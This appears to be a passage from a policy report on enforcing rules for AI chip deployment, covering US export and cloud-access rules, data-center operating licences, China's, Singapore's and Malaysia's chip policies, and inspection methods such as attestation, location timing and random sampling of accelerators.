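BIS could also use a report it already collects. The rule requires a licence to ship AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil but exempts recipients based in the United States, as long as the supplier reports each transaction monthly. According to National Law Review (2026), the report must include the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date and the parties. BIS could start a registry by adding serial numbers, which the report doesn't require.

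A governance feature could help BIS enforce its existing rule. Section 744.24 exempts computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, but not for systems that generate new content. The supplier has to file a report to use the exemption. But an accelerator can rank products and train a language model on the same day, and a report wouldn't reveal the switch. An attestation of the software running on the chip would be better evidence. The exemption is also unclear. Katten noticed that the rule's preamble appears to require a licence for recommender systems after 90 days.

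Even with all these changes, the rule would cover only chips that are subject to American export law and located outside the United States. A full deployment rule would need other legislation.

### Does export law cover a service?

Lawyers doubt that BIS can regulate the sale of computing power at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over exports of goods, software and technology. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider wasn't sending any of those things to the user. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the 2018 law to access through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new statute. The bill had some support from both parties but had not become law by November 18, 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027,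 supporters will have to reintroduce it.

BIS avoids part of the problem by regulating the chip instead of the service. The legal argument for this is strongest for new shipments, because the supplier is exporting something and BIS has long restricted exports according to their use. It is weaker when a chip stays in its rack and only the customer changes, and weakest when a data center has served the same Chinese customer since before the rule, because there has been neither a shipment nor a change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. BIS could still pressure such an operator by denying it more chips, which may be what "future export restrictions" means.

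The Remote Access Security Act wouldn't clearly authorize a hardware condition on cloud licences. Its purpose is to restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips, and a rule requiring certain features in chips that serve French or American customers would go well beyond that. A state that passed its own cloud-licensing law wouldn't have this problem at home, where it can regulate the service directly.

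### Two earlier American schemes

In 2024 BIS created a "validated end user" authorization for data centers, which let approved operators receive AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The AI Diffusion Rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), split it in two. Companies from a short list of countries could get a "universal" authorization, a single approval to build data centers around the world. Companies from most other countries could get a "national" one, which capped the total TPP they could receive. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that BIS would list national validated end users in the regulations, so that exporters could see who qualified. A state could likewise publish a list of its licensed clouds for customers to check. The November 2026 rule abolished the data-center scheme but kept the general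 validated-end-user program.

The Commerce Department also proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud providers in January 2024. It would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department relied on emergency-powers law instead of export law, so the proposal could cover computers inside the United States. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reports in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The proposal would not have required providers to report whether their chips had particular features.

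### Could a state forbid its companies to rent from unlicensed clouds?

A cloud provider in a non-participating state could ignore the licence and keep serving customers in participating ones. Those states could respond by regulating which cloud providers their own companies can buy from. Governments already do this with economic sanctions, which bar their citizens and companies from dealing with certain foreign firms.

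The proposed American procurement rule on Chinese chips is a precedent for trying to hold buyers responsible for the chips behind a service. From December 23, 2027, it would bar federal agencies from buying products or electronic services that include the listed chips, according to DLA Piper (2026). The listed makers include SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, according to *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*. Contractors could reasonably rely on certifications that a product or service contains none of the banned chips, if the summary in PolicyRisk's *Government to Block Shady Semiconductors in Defense Contracts* is right. For computing power, the provider's licence could serve as the certificate.

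Finding violations would be harder. The state could learn little from internet traffic, because companies encrypt it and can manage a long training run without sending much data. It could learn more from payments. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, 760 of them cost about $13 million a year, which auditors should notice in a company's accounts. The state could require large companies to list their computing suppliers each year, and AI developers to name the licensed provider they used for each large model. It would have to rely on whistleblowers to find some of the remaining violations.

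A company could also have a foreign subsidiary rent the chips. To prevent this, the state could extend the ban to foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in its territory, adapting the headquarters test that American rules apply to foreign companies. An independent foreign developer that trained a model on chips without governance features and then sold the model would be harder to deal with. BIS's language about training models "for" a restricted company could be adapted to cover models made to order. A general ban on buying models from developers that use unlicensed chips would be far more disruptive, and a finished model carries no reliable trace of the chips that trained it.

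Such a ban might break the WTO's agreement on trade in services if the state had promised to open its market for computer services. As with an import ban, the state could defend the ban more easily if it applied the same requirement at home.

Participating states could also put pressure on the countries that host unlicensed clouds. In the November rule, BIS says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export-control system. A group of participating states could refuse to sell chips to countries that shelter unlicensed clouds. That would put much more pressure on Malaysia, which buys its accelerators abroad, than on China, which can make its own.

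## How could data-center permits and operating rules be tied to the chips?

Customs checks and cloud licences miss a company that trains models for its own use on accelerators made in its own country. But the company still needs a building with a very large electricity supply. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts, so 50,000 of them can draw 35 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. A site that size needs approval from several public bodies, and a participating state could have any of them ask which chips will be installed.

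### Which permissions could carry a condition on chips?

Procedures vary by country, but the owner of a large data center usually needs permission to use the land, a grid connection and environmental approval, and often asks for public money.

1. Land use. A local council or planning authority decides whether a data center may stand on the site. Its staff know about noise and traffic, not firmware, and the law may stop them from looking further. In England, national policy allows a planning condition only if it is relevant to planning, among other tests, and a chip's security features probably aren't.
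2. Grid connection. A utility or grid operator supplies the power under rules that a regulator approves. Few sites of this size can do without the grid, and the utility can disconnect one that breaks the rules. Texas passed a law in 2025 that makes very large new sites prepare to cut their power use in a grid emergency, so a connection can already come with conditions on how the site runs. Utilities generally have to treat similar customers alike, so the regulator would have to write a chip condition into the rules for everyone.
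3. Environmental approval. Agencies limit the water a site uses and the exhaust from its backup generators. Their authority comes from pollution law, and a court would probably strike down a condition about chip security.
4. Public money. A ministry or development agency that offers grants, cheap land or tax relief can attach almost any condition by contract, but an operator that dislikes the condition can turn the money down. Many American states exempt data-center servers from sales tax. A state could limit the exemption to registered chips with working features, and operators would have to qualify again whenever they bought new servers.

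One national authority, with engineers on its staff, should probably issue a chip licence for each site above a certain power demand. Other bodies would then only have to check that the licence existed. A utility's staff, for example, could ask for a valid licence number before switching on the supply, without needing to understand attestation. Utilities also know who their largest customers are, so the authority could use their records to look for unlicensed sites. A company that ran its data center on its own gas turbines could avoid the utility, but it would still need an air permit, so the environmental agency should check for the licence too.

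### Why a building permit is not enough

A planning authority normally decides on a data center once, often before the operator has ordered any chips, and the building may last for decades. Large cloud companies depreciate their servers over about five or six years, and Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year. An operator could open a site with approved chips and replace all of them three times within 20 years without needing another building permit.

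Smaller changes happen all the time. If 5% of a site's 50,000 accelerators failed each year, staff would replace about 2,500, or nearly 50 a week. Engineers also update firmware, and tenants change.

The chip condition therefore has to be part of an operating licence that expires unless the authority renews it. The operator would register its accelerators when it applied, as a licensed cloud provider would. Every three months, say, it would declare which chips it had added, moved, scrapped or sold, and submit recent attestations from the rest. It could replace failed chips without asking, but would need approval to add more than perhaps a thousand. The authority would compare each declaration with the previous one. If 3,000 chips had left the site and no other site had declared them, the authority would ask where they went.

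Regulators already run schemes like this for other purposes. Under the US Clean Air Act, large sources of pollution need operating permits that last at most five years, and their owners must certify every year that they comply. The European Union already requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use annually, though not their chips' serial numbers.

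The authority would also have to deal with colocation, in which a landlord provides space, power and cooling and tenants install their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper The Star that such landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power, and that most data-center operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Tenants could instead declare their chips directly to the authority, and landlords could admit only registered tenants. The landlord could still report each tenant's power use, which would help expose a tenant that had declared far fewer chips than it ran.

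### China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded sites

China has gone furthest in telling data centers which AI chips to install. In November 2025, Reuters reported that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese-made AI chips. *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that regulators ordered sites less than 30% complete to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along. Some developers suspended projects before breaking ground, including a private company that had planned to use Nvidia chips at a site in a northwestern province.

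The guidance is an example of a condition on public money, and in China that condition could apply to most of the industry. Reuters counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data centers since 2021, and most Chinese data centers have received some. The number of projects the guidance covers is unclear. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources, who didn't identify the regulators behind the order or know whether it applied nationwide. James noted in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, report claims* that the government hadn't published the guidance.

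By June 2026, Chinese officials were drafting a broader plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of data centers, with local suppliers providing at least 80% of technology such as AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites. The plan was still in early discussions and the government hadn't confirmed it, according to *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026).

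It's also unclear whether the 80% would refer to the number of chips or to their computing power. Suppose a site had 8,000 domestic accelerators and 2,000 Nvidia accelerators that were each three times as fast. The domestic chips would make up 80% of the total but provide only 57% of the computing power. For the same reason, a deployment rule that allowed some chips without governance features should limit their total computing power rather than their share of the chips.

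Little is public about whether operators obey the ban. In November 2026, Chinese companies were still using Nvidia chips on a large scale. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that smuggled Nvidia chips supplied 22% of China's AI computing resources. Several large clusters in China contain smuggled hardware, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, and the leading Chinese labs have continued to rely on Nvidia for their flagship models. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the ban, because private companies can build data centers without state money. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* mentions a more suggestive case, the recent discovery of Nvidia B300 chips in a data center used by China Telecom,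 but doesn't say whether the site had state funding.

The government hasn't published any exceptions either, so outsiders can't tell how the case-by-case reviews turned out. Exceptions may matter less now. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* reports that Washington had approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was no longer shipping the chip.

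The ban is good evidence that a government can dictate which chips a data center uses, even after construction has begun, if it controls the funding. It is much weaker evidence on whether a government could enforce a rule about chip features. An inspector can usually identify a chip's maker from its markings, and the maker never changes, but a governance feature can fail, or the owner can disable it after the inspection.

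China may also have a process closer to a rule based on chip features. Nine Chinese AI chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Shanghai Biren and others recently passed a government security review that cleared them for use in sensitive sectors, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*. A state could use the same kind of review to approve chips with governance features, whoever made them. But Chinese regulators have objected to tracking functions in Nvidia's chips, so they might favor chips without such features.

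### The American warning about Huawei's chips

The United States has also tried to control which chips data centers use, including data centers in other countries. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide, in BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), that using advanced Chinese AI chips risked breaking American export law. The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but it applies to any chip above the American performance thresholds whose designer, or the designer's ultimate parent, is based in China or another restricted country.

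BIS considers the chips subject to American export rules because their designers probably used American software or technology, or the factories probably used equipment derived from it. On this theory, the designer needed a licence to send its files to the factory, and the factory needed one to deliver the finished chips. BIS presumes that neither had one. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, service or use an item if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the missing licence as a taint that makes any later activity with the chip a violation too.

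The penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of the right to buy American exports. BIS advises companies that want to use such a chip to confirm with their suppliers that the necessary licences exist. The only exception is for someone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do. BIS named the chips publicly, which made it harder for an operator to claim that it hadn't known.

BIS turned to users because controls on manufacturing had failed to stop Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*, Huawei used intermediaries in 2024 to get enough silicon from TSMC for a million Ascend 910C accelerators. It has many others made by SMIC in China, where American inspectors have no access. The original Ascend 910 remains legal to use, according to the same article, because Huawei bought it from TSMC before the American restrictions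 applied.

The Commerce Department first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Within about a week it removed that phrase and referred instead to the "risks" of using Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025) reported that China's Commerce Ministry said the change did nothing about the policy's "discriminatory nature". The new wording is closer to the guidance itself, in which BIS presumes a violation but lets a company show that the chips were licensed. Crowell & Moring still advised clients to treat the guidance as a ban.

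BIS doesn't appear to have announced any enforcement case against a user of Ascend chips as of early December 2026. The guidance has had little visible effect in China, where the AI company DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Ascend chips, according to Hindustan Times. Malaysia may soon provide a harder test. The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning* reported in 2026 that the country was leaning toward Huawei for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) and was considering the 910C chip. Malaysia's would be the first government outside China known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. When Huawei sought to build a data center for Egypt's government, the Trump administration worked on a counterbid, which suggests it saw competition as a more practical response than prosecution.

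A deployment rule would have two advantages over this approach. First, an inspector wouldn't need to know each chip's history. BIS has to argue about that history, so an Ascend 910 and an Ascend 910B in the same rack can have different legal status. Second, a participating state could apply the rule through its own permits, without claiming authority over factories and users abroad. Few states could copy the American claim to that authority, because it depends on how widely chipmakers use American technology.

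### Singapore's conditions on efficiency

Singapore limits how much data-center capacity companies can build and awards it by competition. In December 2025 the Economic Development Board (EDB) and the media and technology regulator opened a second round for at least 200 megawatts. According to EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), applicants had to design their sites for a power usage effectiveness of 1.25 or lower at full load. This means the whole site, including cooling, could use at most 125 units of energy for every 100 used by its computing equipment. At least half of the power had to come from approved green sources.

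The agencies also required applicants to show that they would use servers and other computing equipment that met a national efficiency standard, SS 715:2025. Of these site rules, this one comes closest to a condition on governance features, because the standard concerns what the equipment does rather than who made it.

More than 20 companies applied. On August 21, 2026, the agencies provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, according to EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The four committed to using only energy-efficient computing equipment. They mainly rent space to tenants that bring their own servers, so they will have to pass the commitment on through their leases.

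Singapore awarded about 80 megawatts of data-center capacity in a 2023 pilot round (EDB, *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre*, 2023). The second round's sustainability requirements are stricter, according to Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application*. A state could also introduce governance features in stages, by giving credit for them in one round and requiring them in the next.

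Singapore shows that operators will accept conditions on the servers themselves when capacity is scarce. But they have little reason to cheat after they win the capacity, because efficient servers lower their electricity bills. A location check offers operators no comparable benefit, and an operator that wanted to hide its chips would have a reason to break it. A chip licence would also need a procedure for checking the equipment that tenants install years later, and EDB's announcements don't include one.

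### Malaysia's plan for disclosure

On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said a law would require data centers to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing the state news agency Bernama, reported that the government also wanted to know each site's location and the operators and large cloud companies behind it. Johari said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and re-exported them. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that six days later he said Malaysia hadn't received evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in violation of American rules.

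Malaysia's government intends to monitor data centers throughout their lives, not only when it approves them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The law is not in force yet. Reuters reported that Malaysia was "considering" it in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), and the Digital Ministry expects to put its data-center bill before Parliament in 2027 if the government approves. Malaysia had approved 117 data-center projects by November, of which 55 were running, so it could still attach conditions to the other 62 before they opened.

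Electricity data would reveal some kinds of fraud. If a tenant had declared 10,000 H100s, which can draw 7 megawatts, and its racks used half a megawatt for months, inspectors would have good reason to visit. Smaller discrepancies would be much harder to spot. Tom's Hardware notes that chips rarely run at exactly their rated power, that other equipment uses electricity too, and that operators may take a long time to install the GPUs they import. Electricity use also can't distinguish chip models. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts, so 7,000 of them can draw the same 7 megawatts as 10,000 H100s while providing over 50% more computing power. Johari didn't say whether operators would have to disclose models and serial numbers, or whether officials would inspect the sites.

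The duty would also be narrower than it first appeared. Johari later said it would cover only GPUs subject to American export controls, The Straits Times reported. If he meant chips from American companies, an operator wouldn't have to declare Huawei's. But under BIS's theory, American export rules also cover Huawei's Ascend 910C, so Malaysia could have to decide whether to ask its own state project for a declaration.

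Disclosure is a useful first step because an authority can't enforce a rule on features without knowing where the chips are. It also demands the least of operators, but Malaysia is starting with little information. Johari's ministry didn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. A list of chips wouldn't show whether their features worked, and an operator could truthfully list chips that lacked them.

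### Would data centers move to places with laxer permits?

Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022, so the largest cloud companies went to Malaysia, which had plenty of land, low construction costs and cheap electricity, according to pv magazine's *Malaysia restricts non-AI data centers, citing energy concerns* (2026). Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, became Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-center hub.

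A chip condition would burden operators much less than a complete halt, so fewer of them would move. But companies can train models almost anywhere, because training doesn't require immediate responses to customers. Training sites are also the most important ones for a deployment rule to cover. A state that adopted the rule alone might lose those sites to a neighbor and keep the smaller data centers that serve local users.

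Governments have good reasons to compete for these sites. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). In February, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia had restricted new data centers unrelated to AI, to protect the grid and water supply, and that projects with benefits for AI would get approval more easily. A deployment rule would put conditions on the projects Malaysia is trying hardest to attract.

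Some evidence also suggests that operators would stay. Royce Tan expects Malaysia's disclosure rules to delay some projects but not change underlying demand. Large sites need power that may take years to secure elsewhere. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that Chinese companies looking for computing power in the United States and Europe would struggle to find clusters big enough to train new models.

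For now, American pressure seems to matter more to Malaysia than the competition for investment. After the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related entities on November 24, Malaysia's trade ministry had its investment agency tell data centers not to host, lease space to or serve any of them, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). Under its November rule, BIS may also blacklist other foreign companies involved in evasion or temporarily ban exports to them, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

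This pressure would weaken if Huawei could supply enough good accelerators, since a host country could then offer lax permits without risking its chip supply. Participating countries would do better to agree on the same minimum license conditions before that happens, so that none can attract investment by omitting one. The United States would need a similar agreement among its states, or a federal law, because the states already compete for data centers with tax exemptions.

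## How could an inspector tell whether the chips comply?

An authority that licenses data centers based on their chips has to keep checking the chips, because operators often replace hardware and update firmware. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, inspectors can't pull them all out of their racks, so the authority would do most of its checking over the network and send people to examine a sample.

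### The declaration and the registry match

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. Before an inspector's visit, the company would submit an inventory with serial numbers, a map of its racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. BIS's existing records are a poor substitute because they show how many chips a customer has received in total, but not how many should be in a particular building today.

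The authority would compare the inventory with the chip registry, as customs would at the border. It would also look for chips that the registry places at the site but the operator hasn't declared, because the operator may have sold them.

Matching serial numbers don't prove that the chips are there. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme replaced equipment that had already gone to China with dummy servers that didn't work but carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. These could have fooled an inspector who checked only the labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and attestation by a powered-on chip to confirm the result.

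### Attestation, and why silence counts as a violation

To request an attestation, the authority's server would send the chip a new random number. The chip would use the secret key its maker installed to sign that number and a short digital fingerprint of its firmware. The server would check the signature against a certificate from the maker and compare the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware. It would reject an old signature because that signature would contain a different number.

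Nvidia currently keeps the list of approved firmware for its own chips. Intel's attestation service can check an Nvidia GPU's evidence itself instead of forwarding it to Nvidia, but it still gets the reference values from Nvidia. A regulator that copied this arrangement would depend on the chipmaker to say which firmware was sound. A state could instead keep its own list, using results from the laboratories that certify chips for import.

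The burden of proof falls on the operator, which has the chips, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that a chip lacks the features. A chip without a key can't sign anything, and a chip with unapproved firmware should produce a fingerprint that isn't on the list. In both cases the authority gets no valid reply, which the rule would treat as a violation unless the operator could explain it.

Other inspection systems can also count a refusal to cooperate against the party being inspected. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares such a refusal to one in a financial audit, where it is itself a sign of guilt. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate. They add that an agreement could make the refusal itself an offense, so no one would have to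 determine what the state was hiding.

Some chips will be silent only because they are broken or being repaired. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, and others would be offline for repairs on any given day. The operator should have to report a dead chip within a few days and keep it for inspectors. If the authority instead allowed half a percent of the site's chips to be silent, the operator could keep 500 chips without governance features and claim they were broken.

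### Checking where the chip is

Attestation shows that a particular chip replied, but not that it replied from the licensed building. To check the chip's location, the authority can time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within 150 kilometers of the server. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower, so the real distance is usually below 100 kilometers, but only the 150-kilometer figure is a firm limit.

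Timings from several landmarks, which are servers at known locations, narrow down where a chip could be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes software that can also estimate the chip's most likely location from several measurements. According to the paper, network timing isn't sufficient on its own, and ordinary GPS signals are vulnerable to faking, though authenticated satellite services may be harder to fake.

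Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the timing method has already worked on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) gives the clearest published numbers, from a test on a cloud server. The test compared the measured round trips with the server's true location and 11 false ones around the world. It accepted the true location and rejected nine of the false ones but couldn't rule out the other two, so passing the test doesn't confirm an address. One of the 169 landmarks that responded appeared to have an impossibly fast connection because its registered location was wrong. An authority would need to verify its landmarks' locations before accusing anyone of a violation.

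The method is also imprecise over short distances, because a chip can take longer to sign its reply than the signal spends traveling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius around Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, covers most of Singapore. This is accurate enough for an export official to check that a chip isn't in Beijing, but a licensing authority would need a landmark inside the data center to tell whether a chip is in the licensed hall or in a warehouse across town.

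Estimates of what a landmark network would cost differ, even when they cite the same report by Brass and Aarne. Ansari gives under $1 million over several years, while Avellar and Grunewald give under $1 million for developing the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even the highest figure is small beside the billions of dollars that 100,000 accelerators cost. A more serious limit is that timing can't locate a chip while it sits in a crate.

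### What Nvidia has built

Nvidia had built a location feature by December 2025 but hadn't released it. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated the feature, an optional update that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older generations, including Hopper, which includes the H100. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that the estimate would be about as accurate as locating a device by its internet address.

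The software that became Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence couldn't disable a chip, and operators could decline to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia (2026) made the tool generally available in May and published the code of the program that runs on customers' servers, so outsiders can see what it collects.

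The data a chip signs matters most to an inspector. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) describes a system in which each chip receives a certificate during production, and the hardware signs data such as power use, temperature and network delay before the software sends it to Nvidia. Nvidia and BIS could then compare the chip's location with the one on the export licence. However, TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) and Saturn Cloud both report that Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's two latest generations. An H100 can produce attestations, but a site full of H100s would apparently send Fleet Intelligence only unsigned readings.

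Nvidia's customers also control some of the information. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, but Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer that used the tool. When Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, it didn't explain how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but hasn't disclosed any penalties for noncompliance.

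A regulator should be wary of relying on a vendor's own count. Tom's Hardware reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying Nvidia had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November, denies wrongdoing. Huang's count may well have been right, but it would have shown only that the chips were there that day, not who was using them or whether they stayed.

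### The visit

Avellar and Grunewald would have inspectors first check that the people who meet them at the site are the ones the company named, a precaution drawn from the Super Micro case, in which one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. The inspectors would then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records, check the labels for signs of tampering, and test that the equipment worked. Under a deployment rule, they would also connect their own verifier to the sampled servers and request attestations from the chips on the spot, so they could read the serial number stored inside each chip as well as the one on its label.

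Inspectors need to arrive without warning. If 1% of the chips at the site lack the features, those 1,000 chips would fit in 125 eight-chip servers. An operator with a week's notice could move the servers out on a few trucks and put them back afterwards. Firmware is even easier to change. Shavit worried that an owner might install the required firmware shortly before an inspection, and suggested requiring chips to attest at an earlier date that they were already running it. The Chip Security Act's audit option wouldn't prevent either problem, since it specifies only "periodic" audits.

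Asking a company for paperwork just before a surprise visit would warn it that inspectors were coming. The authority could avoid this by requiring the rack map, inventory and staff list in each quarterly filing. Inspectors should choose the sample of chips after they arrive and the doors are under watch, because a list sent the night before would tell the operator which chips to prepare. The licence would have to guarantee entry within an hour or two, including to rooms leased to tenants. States have accepted comparable intrusions from rivals. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles.

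Instead of sending inspectors, the authority could require the operator to send it specific chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and have the owner deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had been moved abroad probably couldn't be brought back in time. They think the burden would be light, because data centers already swap out failed chips and the authority could lend replacements, but that depends on the size of the sample. Requesting 300 chips every quarter from a site with 100,000 would mean 1,200 removals a year, compared with about 450 for ordinary failures.

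Live video is a cheaper check. An auditor tells staff where to point the camera and asks them to do unscripted things, such as holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video's effectiveness as medium, partly because AI can now generate fake footage in real time. They rate visits, return requests and location timing as high. They propose running location timing continuously, using video to follow up, and saving visits for high-risk sites and unexplained anomalies.

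### How many chips does an inspector need to examine?

Suppose a share *q* of the chips on site is featureless and an inspector draws *n* of them at random. Each draw has a chance of 1 − *q* of picking a compliant chip. The chance that all *n* draws pick compliant chips is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one featureless chip is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips lack governance features, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% lack the features, the chance falls to about 26%.

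| Featureless share | Featureless chips among 100,000 | Chance that 300 draws find one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 500 | 78% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 26% | 2,995 |

The size of the site hardly affects these chances, so 300 draws are about as good at finding a 1% share among 10,000 chips as among a million. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, so the authority should base its sample size on how many chips without the features it is willing to miss. A thousand H100s running for a year at 40% of full speed would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A hundred would perform a tenth of that, so an authority worried about large training runs might reasonably accept a 26% chance of finding that many chips without the features.

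Repeated visits improve the odds. If 0.1% of the chips stayed featureless all year and inspectors drew a new sample of 300 each quarter, they would have a 70% chance of finding at least one. A test that misses some featureless chips lowers the odds, because the formula assumes that the inspector recognizes every one in the sample. If the test caught only half of them, *q* in the formula would become *q*/2, and the 95% chance would fall to 78%.

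### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit, then at Harvard, developed this sampling approach for the more ambitious purpose of proving that nobody had carried out a forbidden training run. In his scheme, firmware interrupts each chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that the chip is holding. It stores a short fingerprint of the copy where the owner can't change it. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data and settings.

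An inspector who samples a chip confirms its serial number, looks for physical tampering and reads the stored fingerprints. The developer must then show which declared training run produced each fingerprint. Inspectors need to catch only one chip from a forbidden run, because its fingerprint would have to match a run that the developer hid or misdescribed.

Shavit's formula is the one above with two additions. It calculates *q* from the size of the training run, since a larger run needs more chips, and it allows for chips that happened not to save a copy. He assumed that each H100 saved one copy every ten days on average, and that inspectors wanted a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days. If an owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips a year to catch a run the size of PaLM, a Google model that took 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. They would need to examine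 771 chips a year to catch a run of 10²⁵ operations, and 60 to catch one of 1.3 × 10²⁶.

The simple formula gives nearly the same answer. A run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days needs about 3,800 H100s, or 3.8% of the owner's chips. To have a 90% chance of drawing at least one of them, an inspector would need to make 60 draws a month, or about 730 a year.

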